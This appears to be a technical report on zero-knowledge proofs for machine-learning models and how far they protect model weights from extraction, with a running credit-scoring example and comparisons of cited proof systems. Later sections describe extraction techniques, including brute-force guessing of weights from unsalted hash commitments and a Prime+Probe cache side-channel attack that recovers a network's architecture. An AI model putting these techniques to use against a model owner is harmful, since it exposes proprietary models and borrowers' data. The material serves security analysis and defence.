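# Zero-knowledge proofs of training and accuracy, model extraction, and the exposure of weights in federated learning

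## Model extraction, zero-knowledge proofs and federated learning: the basics

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a machine-learning model can use one to show that the model reaches a certain accuracy, or that it came from a certain training process, without handing the model over. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. The two methods keep different things private, though people often group them as privacy technologies. They differ most over model extraction, in which someone obtains a model, or a copy that behaves like it, without the owner's consent.

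A lender might use a private model to score mortgage applicants. Its regulator wants evidence that the scores are accurate, and the lender may also want to train the model jointly with other banks, which have data on borrowers it has not seen. Which outsiders could then obtain the model: the regulator, the applicants who receive scores, the partner banks, or whoever runs the server that coordinates the joint training?

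At present the lender would probably satisfy the regulator with documents. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, describe US banks sending examiners and outside validators their validation reports and test results, and not infrequently the model's weights and the validation data too. Every recipient is then a new place from which the model or the customers' records could leak. (The pressure to do this is softer than it may sound. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened as part of sound validation, but it sets no enforceable standard. It replaced the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, around which Uddin and colleagues designed their system.)

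### Weights, gradients and a toy model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with its architecture, the arrangement of operations that uses those numbers, they determine what the model computes. A very small scorer is enough to show this. It has three features, say an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, each rescaled to a small number, and it computes

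p = sigmoid(w·x + b), with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5.

Here x is the applicant's three features, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The offset b also counts as a weight, so the lender's whole secret is four numbers. An applicant with x = (0.5, 1, 1) gets w·x + b = 1 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so p = 0.5.

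Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are on known cases. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment needed to reduce it. Under the usual rule, given in *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), the new weights equal the old weights minus the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. For this logistic scorer with the standard loss, the gradient on one record is (p − y)·x, where y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. If the applicant above repaid, the gradient is −0.5 × (0.5, 1, 1) = (−0.25, −0.5, −0.5) for the three feature weights and −0.5 for the offset. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (2.025, −0.95, 0.55) and the offset to −0.45, and the same applicant would now score about 0.54.

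### What counts as extraction

The term "model extraction" comes from work on prediction services. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) define the attacker as someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and who wants a second model that gives the same outputs on close to 100% of some range of inputs. This report uses the term more broadly, because an attacker might also get the weights from a partner's server or from the computer that generates a proof.

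Exact extraction means recovering the weights themselves, up to changes that leave the model's behaviour the same. Many different sets of weights compute the same thing, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a common type of neural network, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all those leading out of it does not change the output. Functional extraction requires only a copy whose outputs agree with the original's on most inputs, whatever its weights. For the toy scorer, the two kinds of extraction are nearly the same, since two logistic scorers that give every possible applicant the same p must have the same four numbers. For a large network, a functional copy can have very different weights from the original.

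Jagielski and colleagues also distinguish how closely a copy matches the original model, including its mistakes, from how accurately it performs the task. Which one an attacker needs depends on the motive. A rival who wants to lend without paying for model development needs only accuracy, and would probably prefer a copy without the mistakes. A loan applicant who wants to know which figures to inflate on the form needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the lender's model.

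A rival bank can train a credit-scoring model on its own loans, and that model may agree with a lender's on many applicants. This is not extraction, because the rival used nothing from the lender. Extraction should be measured by how much closer an attacker gets to matching the lender's model by using information the lender reveals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and commitments

A proof involves a public statement and a witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. For the lender, the statement might be "the weights I have fixed classify at least 90 percent of these 1,000 loans correctly", and the witness would be the weights. The proof has to be sound, meaning that a lender whose weights reach only 80 percent has a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted. It also has to reveal nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers formalize this requirement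 with a simulator, an algorithm that produces a convincing transcript without having the witness.

"The weights I have fixed" refers to a commitment, a short value that the lender publishes in advance. The commitment is hiding, so it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it. Without the binding property, a lender could prove the accuracy of a good model and score applicants with a cheaper one. *Certified but Private* (2026) defines these two standard properties, and *PANDA*, a proof system for guarantees about neural networks, relies on them.

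To generate the proof, the lender first rewrites the model's computation as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. The weights must become whole numbers too. Multiplying the toy scorer's weights by 2 gives 4, −2, 1 and −1; real systems use a much finer scale and accept a small rounding error. Steps like the sigmoid, which do not reduce to a few multiplications, usually use a public table of precomputed values. The lender then commits to the intermediate numbers and shows that they are consistent with one another. In many systems the regulator checks them only at a few random points, so checking takes far less computation than proving. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, say the method suits machine learning because checking takes so little computation and the checker never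 needs the witness.

### Proofs of training, accuracy and inference

Peng and colleagues classify proofs by the stage of a model's life they cover. A proof of accuracy (their "verifiable testing") shows that the committed weights reach a stated score on a given dataset. The regulator in the example needs this kind of proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built such a system for ordinary neural networks and some simpler models, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The owner proves the model's output on each test case, attaches a fingerprint of the weights, and can then wrap everything in a further proof that shows only the final score.

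A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produce a given output on a given input. South and colleagues use it to check that everyday decisions come from the audited model. An applicant who doubts a decision can demand a proof that the score came from weights with the same fingerprint as the audited ones. With the toy scorer, the applicant's features (0.5, 1, 1) and the score 0.5 would be public, and the four weights would stay in the witness.

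A proof of training concerns where the weights came from, and authors use the term for two different statements. The stricter statement is that the committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines proof of training this way for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model out of many decision trees, and requires that the proof leak nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. Such a proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of a mid-sized image classifier, and a large language model takes a great many steps to train.

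Liang and colleagues therefore prove something weaker. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test text, so the trainer cannot tune them to the test. The trainer then proves the loss that the committed weights reach on that text. Proving time no longer depends on how long training took. For the operations they benchmarked, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. But the proof now establishes only a score, not which data or algorithm produced the weights. As with a proof of accuracy, the question for extraction is what the score reveals.

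### Who wants these proofs, and how ready they are

Auditors want zero-knowledge proofs because the alternatives are poor. South and colleagues note that outsiders mostly have to take a developer's published results on trust, and that some consequential systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have no public interface to test. Even when a system has one, the provider could quietly serve a different model from the one it advertised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes such proofs as part of the technical basis for multilateral oversight, where states or companies would have to check each other's claims about models that none of them will hand over.

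How ready the technology is depends heavily on the size of the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and placed zero-knowledge proofs of inference in the "requires R&D" category, or roughly 5 to 10 years away. None of the four large providers in the assessment offered such proofs, and the cost of generating one for a frontier model was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Ansari gives the same rating to evaluation results backed by cryptographic evidence. The 131 seconds that Liang and colleagues reported a month later make the rating look somewhat pessimistic for occasional audits. However, their figure covers only selected operations on a single short text, and an audit would need many texts.

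A lender's model is far smaller. Uddin and colleagues split 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches. Proving the size of the gap in favourable outcomes between demographic groups took under 4 seconds a batch, and proving how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes took about 15 seconds a batch. Speed is therefore not the obstacle for a lender. The system is still a prototype, and they specified some parts without building them, including a separate commitment to the model's weights.

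### One round of federated averaging

Joint training with the partner banks works quite differently. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. They also introduced federated averaging, the method that most later versions start from. A server keeps the current model. In each round it picks some participants and sends them the current weights. Each participant trains the model on its own records for a while, using the gradient rule above, and sends the resulting weights back. The server then averages these weights, counting each participant in proportion to its number of records, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

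Suppose the server sends out the toy scorer, whose income weight is 2. A bank with 300 loan records trains the scorer on them and returns an income weight of 2.2, and a bank with 100 records returns 1.8. The server computes 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 2.1, does the same for the other three weights, and sends out the new scorer.

The loan records never leave the banks, which was the aim of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues wanted to train on typed text and photographs without collecting them in a data centre. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, calls the approach promising because keeping the raw data where it is reduces the risk to privacy. But the model goes to every participating bank in every round, so no bank has to attack anything to get it.

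The lender's situation thus involves two secrets that are easy to confuse. One is the model's weights, and the other is the training data, which in joint training belongs to several banks. A proof of training in the strict sense hides both from the regulator. Federated averaging, in its basic form, shares the weights with all participants and is meant to protect only the data. Even that protection is partial, since an update computed from records can reveal something about them. Gradient inversion reconstructs records from updates, and secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Tramèr and colleagues found that an extracted model can also expose its training data, in some cases because the model contains training records.

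### The argument

The case for relying on zero-knowledge proofs against extraction is usually left implicit. Spelled out, it has three premises:

- P1. The proof reveals only its statement.
- P2. The statement reveals nothing useful about the weights.
- P3. The attacker has no other channel to the model.
- Conclusion: the attacker cannot extract the model.

If all the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because the attacker receives nothing useful. But each premise can fail on its own. P1 fails if the proof, or the computer that generates it, leaks information about the weights, for instance through a running time that varies with them. P2 fails if the statement itself contains such information, as when the lender publishes the model's output on every test case along with the score. P3 fails if the attacker can query the model or gets the weights in some other way.

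Cryptography supplies only P1. P2 depends on what the regulator asks the lender to prove and how often. P3 depends on what else the lender does with the model, and it is false for the partner banks from the first round of joint training.

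## What a zero-knowledge proof of training hides and what its definition concedes

P1, the premise that a proof reveals only its statement, is a theorem for many proof systems under stated assumptions. But the theorem shows only that the proof adds nothing to the information already taken as given. For a proof of inference, that information includes the model's output. For a proof of training, it includes the training recipe and the commitments, and a badly made commitment can reveal a lot.

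### The simulation definition

Suppose the regulator records everything it sees during a proof: the statement, the lender's messages and its own random choices. This record is the transcript. To define "reveals nothing" directly, one would have to list everything the transcript might reveal, which nobody can do. The standard definition asks for a simulator instead. The simulator receives the statement but not the witness, and it has to produce transcripts that no efficient algorithm can tell from real ones noticeably better than by guessing. In slightly simplified notation, Wang and Hoang (2022), in *ezDPS*, write this as

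view(⟨P(w), V(z)⟩(statement)) ≈ S(statement, z).

The left side is the transcript of a real exchange between the prover P, who holds the witness w, and a verifier V. The right side is the output of the simulator S, and ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart.

This shows that the proof adds no knowledge of the weights. Suppose the regulator had a program that could recover the lender's income weight from a real transcript, and ran it on a simulated one. If the program failed, it would distinguish real transcripts from simulated ones, which the definition rules out. If it succeeded, the regulator could have learned the weight by simulating a transcript and running the program, without hearing from the lender.

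The z in the formula stands for anything the verifier already knew, such as a thousand of the lender's credit decisions that a regulator might have collected. The simulator gets those too, so the proof adds nothing to them either. P1 can therefore hold even when P3 is false and the attacker has another channel to the model.

It may seem odd that a simulator can exist at all. If an algorithm without the weights can produce a convincing transcript, why can't a cheating lender? A small example shows the difference. The lender commits to a single number, the toy scorer's income weight, which became 4 when the lender scaled the weights to whole numbers. All results below are remainders after division by 23. (Exponents repeat every 11, because 2¹¹ and 3¹¹ both leave remainder 1.) The lender picks a random number, 3, and publishes

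C = 2⁴ × 3³ = 18.

This is a Pedersen commitment, one of the standard kinds, with absurdly small numbers. The lender now proves that it knows a weight and a random number that give 18:

1. The lender picks two random masks, 5 and 2, and sends A = 2⁵ × 3² = 12.
2. The regulator sends a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The lender answers with s = 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, which is 6 after removing 11, and t = 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, which is 0.
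4. The regulator checks that 2ˢ × 3ᵗ equals A × Cᶜ. Both sides come to 18.

Because the mask 5 was random, the answer s = 6 was equally likely whatever the weight. The simulator does the steps in the opposite order. It picks c = 3, s = 6 and t = 0 at random and then solves the check for A, which gives 12. This is the same transcript, it turns up with the same probability, and the simulator never used the weight. A cheating lender can't do this because it has to send A before it knows c. (With only 11 possible challenges it could still guess correctly one time in 11. Real systems have far too many challenges for that.)

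The lender has to use new masks each time, because if it answered two different challenges with the same masks, the regulator could subtract one answer from the other and solve for the weight.

The simulator above works for a regulator who picks the challenge at random. A regulator who chose challenges strategically would require a more elaborate simulator. Many practical systems avoid this problem by computing the challenge with a hash function, so the regulator sends nothing. Their security is then usually proved by treating the hash as a truly random function, an idealization called the random-oracle model.

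### What the ezDPS definition gives the simulator

ezDPS is a system for proofs of inference. A client sends a data sample to a company's classifier and gets back a predicted class and a proof. Wang and Hoang assume that the company may cheat on the computation and that the client follows the protocol but would like to learn the model. Their definition of zero-knowledge compares two experiments.

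In the real experiment, the company commits to its weights w using a random value r. The attacker sees the commitment and chooses an input x. The company then returns the output y and a proof that the committed weights produce y on x.

In the simulated experiment, one part of the simulator makes up the commitment and the public parameters. It gets r and an upper bound n on the number of weights, but not the weights. The attacker again chooses x. A second part of the simulator then produces y and a proof. This part has "oracle access to y = mlip(w, x)", where mlip is the company's whole inference pipeline, so it can get the answer from the real model. The scheme is zero-knowledge if the attacker can't tell the simulated experiment from the real one.

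The definition makes a concession by giving the simulator this oracle access. The simulator lacks the weights, but it must receive an output computed from them, because the real transcript contains the true output and an invented one would sometimes be wrong. The theorem therefore shows that the proof reveals nothing beyond the output, but it doesn't establish how much the output itself reveals. An attacker who could work out the weights from outputs alone would do equally well in both experiments, and the scheme would still satisfy the definition. The size bound n is a smaller concession of the same kind.

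In a passage headed "Out-of-scope attacks", Wang and Hoang distinguish what leaks from the proof from what leaks from the result. They cite known attacks that rebuild a model from its results, and leave these to other defences that a company could add. Their system returns only the predicted class, without numerical scores, which makes such attacks 50 to 100 times harder, according to earlier work they cite. Whether that is enough depends on how many queries an attacker can make.

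This division seems reasonable, because a proof system can't hide an output that the client is supposed to receive. But when a proven prediction service is called "zero-knowledge", the term describes only the proofs. The service could fully satisfy it and still reveal the model through its answers.

A proof of training in the strict sense is allowed to leak less than a proof of accuracy or a proof of inference. Its statement contains no prediction or score, and the standard in *ZKBoost* allows nothing to leak beyond the commitments, so the simulator needs no oracle. Publishing a strict proof of training therefore carries less risk of model extraction, at least if the commitments are sound and the data stays secret.

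### A proof of training, step by step

Kaizen is an example of such a proof for neural networks. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) designed it for ordinary gradient descent, in which each iteration computes the gradient on a small batch of records and adjusts the weights.

The trainer begins by committing to the dataset and the weights.

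It then proves each iteration. In the toy scorer, the single update worked out earlier moved the income weight from 2 to 2.025. The proof has to show that every step of that calculation is correct, including the weighted sum, the sigmoid, the error, the gradient and each new weight. It also has to show that the old weights and the borrower's record match the commitments. Every number in the calculation except the learning rate is part of the witness. In Kaizen's benchmark, one iteration performs this kind of calculation for a batch of 16 and carries the errors back through all the layers of the network.

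Proving each of these facts separately would take far too long, so Kaizen uses the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a very large sum through a short series of random challenges. Each challenge reduces the claim to a smaller one, until the only claim left is about the committed numbers at one random point.

Finally, the trainer combines the proofs. The proof for iteration 500 also shows that a valid proof exists for iteration 499, which in turn covers iteration 498, and so on back to the start. The regulator checks only the last proof. Its size and checking time therefore don't grow with the length of training, and the trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how many iterations to run.

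At the end, the regulator knows:

- the architecture of the network
- the training procedure, including settings such as the learning rate
- the commitments to the data and the weights
- in some systems, the number of training steps.

The weights, training data, gradients and all intermediate values stay secret at every stage. Hiding the gradients matters because a gradient can reveal the training record it was computed from.

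The public part can include valuable information. Peng and colleagues define verifiable training relative to an agreed architecture and agreed hyperparameters, the settings that the trainer chooses rather than learns from data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training process is often a trade secret, and that these proofs don't hide it because the public proof or the checking algorithm essentially encodes it. This probably matters little to the lender, since the method for fitting a logistic scorer is widely known. But revealing the process could seriously harm a company whose advantage lies in how it trains, even if no weights leak.

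The recipe is most revealing when the data isn't secret. Anyone who has the training data, the procedure and the random seed can rerun the training and get the same weights, apart from rounding differences between machines. A proof of training on a public dataset would still be zero-knowledge, because it would add nothing to what retraining gives. But the secrecy of the weights would then depend on the seed and on how much computation retraining takes. With a proof of training, P2 depends mainly on the data staying private. The lender's loan records are private, so the premise looks solid for the lender.

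P2 weakens if the proof of training is only a first stage. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can then request the value of an arbitrary function, and the provider computes the answer privately and publishes it with another proof. Each answer is part of a new statement, so the concession grows with every request. The cryptography would even allow a function that returns the first weight. Someone has to decide which functions are acceptable, and the zero-knowledge property doesn't help with that decision.

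Still, this is far safer for the lender than sending the regulator its model file. No one can steal the weights from the regulator after a proof of training, because the regulator never had them. Kaizen's final proof is 1.36 megabytes for a network of 10 million weights, which would occupy about 40 megabytes at four bytes each. The small size doesn't protect the weights, since a short proof without proper masking can still leak information about them. A proof of training removes nearly all the risk from one of the outsiders in the mortgage example, the regulator.

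### Other designs and what they make public

The idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training goes back to 2023 work by Garg and colleagues, whom *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits with formulating it and with early measurements of which parts of training take the most computation to prove. Their statement is the strict one. Liang and colleagues describe the early protocols, including this one, as mostly restricted to demonstration-level models such as logistic regression. That restriction limits a developer of neural networks but not the lender, whose scorer is a logistic regression.

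*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses neural networks, with an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. The two agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of training steps, the optimization algorithm and the learning rates, so these are public. The company hides the data and the weights using Pedersen commitments. As in ezDPS, the security model assumes that the verifier follows the protocol but may try to learn the secrets.

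zkDL's technical contribution concerns the ReLU, a function that neural networks apply millions of times. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, which is trivial for a computer but awkward to express through additions and multiplications. The company therefore commits to two extra secrets for each such number, its size and its sign, from which the rest follows by arithmetic. These extra commitments also free the proof from the order in which training happened. The company can stack the same operation from many layers and many training steps and prove the whole stack at once.

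Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, question whether the training run is the right thing to prove. Training uses a random seed, for instance to set the starting weights and shuffle the records, and in many systems the prover chooses it. A dishonest lender could train 1,000 models with 1,000 seeds, each time following the procedure exactly, and keep the one that rejects a certain applicant. The proof of training for that model would be perfectly valid. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 such models and compared them with a reference model. By choosing among the seeds, a prover could push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions to the opposite class. (They count a prediction as confident if the probability is at least 0.05 away from one half.)

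They prove something about the finished model instead. Let w_opt be the weights that minimize the loss L on the committed data. The statement is that the committed weights w lie within a distance ε of w_opt, which they call optimum vicinity. It would be hard to compute w_opt exactly, but nobody needs to. At w_opt the gradient is zero. If the loss includes the common penalty term (λ/2)‖w‖², which discourages large weights, the gradient must grow by at least λ for every unit of distance from w_opt. A small gradient therefore means that w is close:

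‖w − w_opt‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

With λ = 0.25 and a gradient of length 0.001, the weights lie within 0.004 of the best ones. Similar weights give similar predictions for models like the toy scorer, whose outputs can't change abruptly. This limits what a dishonest lender can gain by picking its seed.

The proof covers one gradient computation, however long the training took. Depending on the type of circuit, the statement is up to 5 or up to 246 times smaller than one that covers the whole run. The proof also keeps more of the training method private, since the regulator has to know the loss function and λ but not the optimizer, the learning rate or the number of steps.

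The method needs a convex loss, one where training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two classic types of classifier, both qualify, and Tan and colleagues tested them on five real datasets. They also list ways to rewrite some neural networks as convex problems, but the method doesn't apply directly to a deep network trained in the usual way. Convexity also weakens secrecy. Since there is only one best set of weights, anyone who obtained the lender's training data could compute it and would then know the lender's weights to within ε, even without knowing the seed.

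### What the proofs cost

In February 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported 22 minutes of proving per iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier. That was 43 times faster than generic methods for combining proofs. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for the same system, presumably from a later version of the paper.

Newer systems are faster, though on different kinds of model. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries information forward from one character to the next. Proving one iteration takes 70.1 seconds for a network with 12 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a kind of training that needs less computation, in which the developer adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to a language model and trains only those.

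| System | Date | What it proves | Proving time per step | Final proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | 2023 | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | under 1 second | not comparable | not comparable |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | February 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |
| SUMMER, by Li and Fan | September 2025 | recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds | 165 KB | 20 ms |
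| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | October 2025 | adapter for a language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |

The rows are hard to compare because the networks and hardware differ. zkDL's figure, in particular, comes from a graphics processor and a design that doesn't fold the whole run into one proof of constant size. But the rows give a sense of scale. Proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take Kaizen about five months, SUMMER eight days, and the smaller adapter two days. Extra guarantees add proving time. Liang and colleagues cite around 100 hours for a proof that training on CIFAR-10, a small standard set of images, met a differential privacy guarantee.

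None of these results approaches the scale of pretraining a large language model. The computation that proofs require also affects secrecy indirectly, because it pushes developers towards statements that take less work to prove, such as the loss score that Liang and colleagues prove. Publishing a score reveals information about the weights that a strict proof of training wouldn't.

### Commitments that hide the weights and commitments that don't

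A proof that reveals "nothing beyond the commitments" can still leak information through the commitments themselves. The simplest way to commit to a set of weights is to publish their hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The hash is binding because nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same one. But the same file always produces the same hash, so anyone can test a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing the results.

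For a small model, this is enough to extract the model exactly. If each of the toy scorer's four scaled weights is a whole number between −8 and 7, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible models. A laptop could hash them all in well under a second, and the one whose hash matches is the lender's model. With 16 bits per weight, the number of possible models rises to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Searching them all would take a lot of computation but might still be possible for a determined attacker, who could also narrow the range by training a similar model on other loans.

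An attacker can test particular candidates against a published hash, even though searching all possible sets of a billion weights is infeasible. Suppose a company advertises a private model and publishes the hash of its weights. A competitor downloads the popular open-weight models, converts each to the same format and hashes it. If one of the hashes matches, the "private" model is an open one, and the competitor already has every weight. A mismatch shows little, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. Outsiders can also infer from matching hashes that two products use the same model, or that a model hasn't changed since its last audit.

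A simple remedy is for the company to add a long random number, called a salt, to the weights before hashing and keep it secret. A competitor would then have to guess the salt as well. The random value r in ezDPS's commitment serves the same purpose.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of ezDPS), a proof system for the outputs of language models, uses both approaches. It proves a model's computation one layer at a time and has to commit to the numbers that pass between layers, known as activations. It does this with Pedersen-style commitments, each with its own random value. For the weights, the provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of SHA-256 hashes whose top value depends on every weight. Wang describes no salt for this tree, so the published root, as described, would let anyone test whether the provider's model is a known open-weight one.

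This is consistent with Wang's zero-knowledge theorem, in which the simulator receives the Merkle root, the input and the output, and the proof adds nothing to those three. But Wang also concludes that NanoZK reduces model extraction to inverting SHA-256, which is too strong because it assumes an attacker who has only the root and no candidate model. An attacker can avoid inverting the hash by guessing the model or by learning from the outputs, which the simulator also receives.

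NanoZK's claim that its published hashes hide the activations rests on the assumptions that SHA-256 behaves like a random oracle and that the activations are unpredictable, meaning that an attacker's best single guess at them has a negligible chance of being right. Wang argues that the activations are unpredictable because the users' prompts are. The full version of the protocol doesn't need the second assumption, because it hashes the blinded commitments instead of the activations. Wang doesn't assume that the weights are unpredictable, an assumption that would be false for any model the attacker can download.

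### How long the secret lasts

A regulator may keep proofs on file for decades, and someone may eventually break the cryptography behind them. The type of commitment determines what a break would expose.

A Pedersen commitment is perfectly hiding. The lender in the small example committed to the weight 4 with the random number 3 and published 18. But 2⁷ × 3⁴ is also 18, so the weight could have been 7 with the random number 4. Each of the 11 possible weights has exactly one random number that gives 18. An attacker with unlimited computing power could list all 11 pairs but would have no reason to prefer any of them.

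The binding property is weaker, because it holds only as long as the lender can't write 3 as a power of 2. Finding the exponent is easy in the example, since 2⁸ leaves remainder 3 after division by 23. A lender who knows the exponent is 8 can work out that 7 and 4 fit the same commitment and later claim to have committed to 7. At realistic sizes, finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Such a machine would let a dishonest lender cheat in new proofs under the old system, but it would not extract a weight from a commitment made years before.

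Other commitments have the opposite strengths. A lender could, for example, encrypt its weights with a scheme in which each ciphertext has only one possible decryption, and publish the result. This commitment would be perfectly binding, but only the difficulty of breaking the encryption would hide the weights. Anyone who kept a copy could read them once the encryption failed. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because perfect hiding requires that one published value fit many secrets and perfect binding requires that it fit only one.

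Perfectly hiding commitments are also not enough, because the rest of the transcript must be secure too. The ≈ in Wang and Hoang's definition means indistinguishable to efficient algorithms, so the definition guarantees nothing against an attacker who can break the underlying assumptions. In NanoZK, the commitments to the activations are perfectly hiding, but Wang shows only that real and simulated layer proofs look alike to an efficient attacker. For a guarantee to survive future codebreaking, real and simulated transcripts would need to be nearly identical as probability distributions, as in the small example above.

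This may not matter much for the lender's weights, since the lender will probably replace the scorer within a few years. But the witness in a proof of training also includes the borrowers' records, which could still be sensitive decades later.

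## Leakage from the prover's computer and from proofs that are not zero-knowledge

The simulation definition covers the messages that the lender sends to its regulator, but not the computer that produces them, whose running time and memory use may depend on the model. The guarantee also requires software that adds the random masks, such as the 5 and the 2 in the small commitment example, and some proof systems leave them out. Either problem can make P1 false for a deployed system even though the published security theorem is still correct.

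### Watching a prover through the cache

Companies often rent computing power in data centres, where programs belonging to different customers may share a processor. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that one program can work out the architecture of a private neural network while another program on the same machine generates a zero-knowledge proof about it. The attacking program needs no special privileges and can't read the prover's memory.

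It uses the cache, a small, fast memory in which the processor keeps recently used data. The cache consists of many sets, and each memory address belongs to one of them. Programs that share a cache compete for the space in each set. The attacking program repeats three steps, known as Prime+Probe:

1. It fills a set with its own data.
2. It waits about half a microsecond while the prover runs.
3. It reads its data back and measures how long the reads take.

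A slow read means the prover probably used an address in that set and pushed the attacker's data out. One reading is of little use by itself, but Deng and colleagues monitored 64 sets for a whole proof, which gave them a detailed but noisy record of the prover's memory use over time.

### Why the prover's memory use follows the model

If a prover made the same sequence of memory accesses for every model, a record of those accesses would contain nothing about the model. Deng and colleagues attacked EZKL and TeleSparse, two systems whose memory accesses vary with the model. Both build on Halo2, a general proof system in which the prover fills in a large table of numbers and then proves that the table obeys certain rules. Each operation in the network takes up some cells of the table, so a larger layer requires more memory reads and writes.

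The clearest case is the convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position the prover multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. In the example that Deng and colleagues use, the image has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, and the layer has 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3. Each position of a filter needs a sum of

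3 × 3 × 3 = 27 products,

and the layer needs 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264 such sums. With 5 × 5 filters, each sum would have 75 products, so each burst of activity would last longer. With 128 filters, the bursts would stay the same length, but the prover would sweep across the image twice as many times. The attacker can also estimate how far the filter moves at each step, because neighbouring positions share some of their data, though this signal is weaker.

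These patterns depend on the sizes of the layers and not on the values of the weights, so the attack recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. The toy scorer, for example, needs one sum of three products whatever its weights are.

EZKL also runs through the model twice for each proof, first to count the cells it will need and then to fill them in. The second run repeats most of the work because EZKL doesn't save the intermediate results. Having two runs helps the attacker, since some operations look alike in one and different in the other. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each window, slides across the image much as a convolution does, so the two look similar in the counting run. In the second run, the prover sorts numbers for pooling and multiplies them for a convolution. The remaining cryptographic work operates on whole columns of the table and reveals roughly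 how large the model is, but little about any single layer.

Researchers had already used cache attacks to recover architectures from ordinary inference, where a model makes predictions without proving anything. Proving is in some ways harder for an attacker to interpret because it has several phases. However, fast inference libraries merge and rearrange their operations, which blurs the link between a layer's dimensions and its memory accesses, while EZKL leaves that link explicit. A company that runs a secret network on shared machines therefore already faces this kind of risk, and generating proofs gives an attacker one more program to exploit.

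### What the attack recovered

The attacker prepares by running the same proof software on its own layers. Deng and colleagues took layer configurations from public image classifiers, recorded 60 proofs for each, and trained neural networks to identify a layer's type and dimensions from a stretch of cache activity. During the attack, they kept several candidates for each stretch, then searched for a combination in which each layer's output had the size that the next layer accepts.

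Deng and colleagues tested the attack on two well-known image classifiers. VGG16 is a plain chain of layers, while ResNet-18 has shortcuts that carry data past some layers, and the attacker has to find where these shortcuts begin and end. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model and proof system, and each trial used the record of a single proof.

| | EZKL, VGG16 | EZKL, ResNet-18 | TeleSparse, VGG16 | TeleSparse, ResNet-18 |
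|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of operation correct | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Layer dimensions correct | 95.6% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| Exact topology recovered | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

The averages are 98.6% for types of operation and 93.2% for layer dimensions, which Deng and colleagues call hyperparameters. The attack recovered the exact topology of ResNet-18, with every operation in the right order and every connection in the right place, in 50 of 60 trials (83.3%). Without the consistency checks, the averages fall to 86.7% for types and 85.8% for dimensions.

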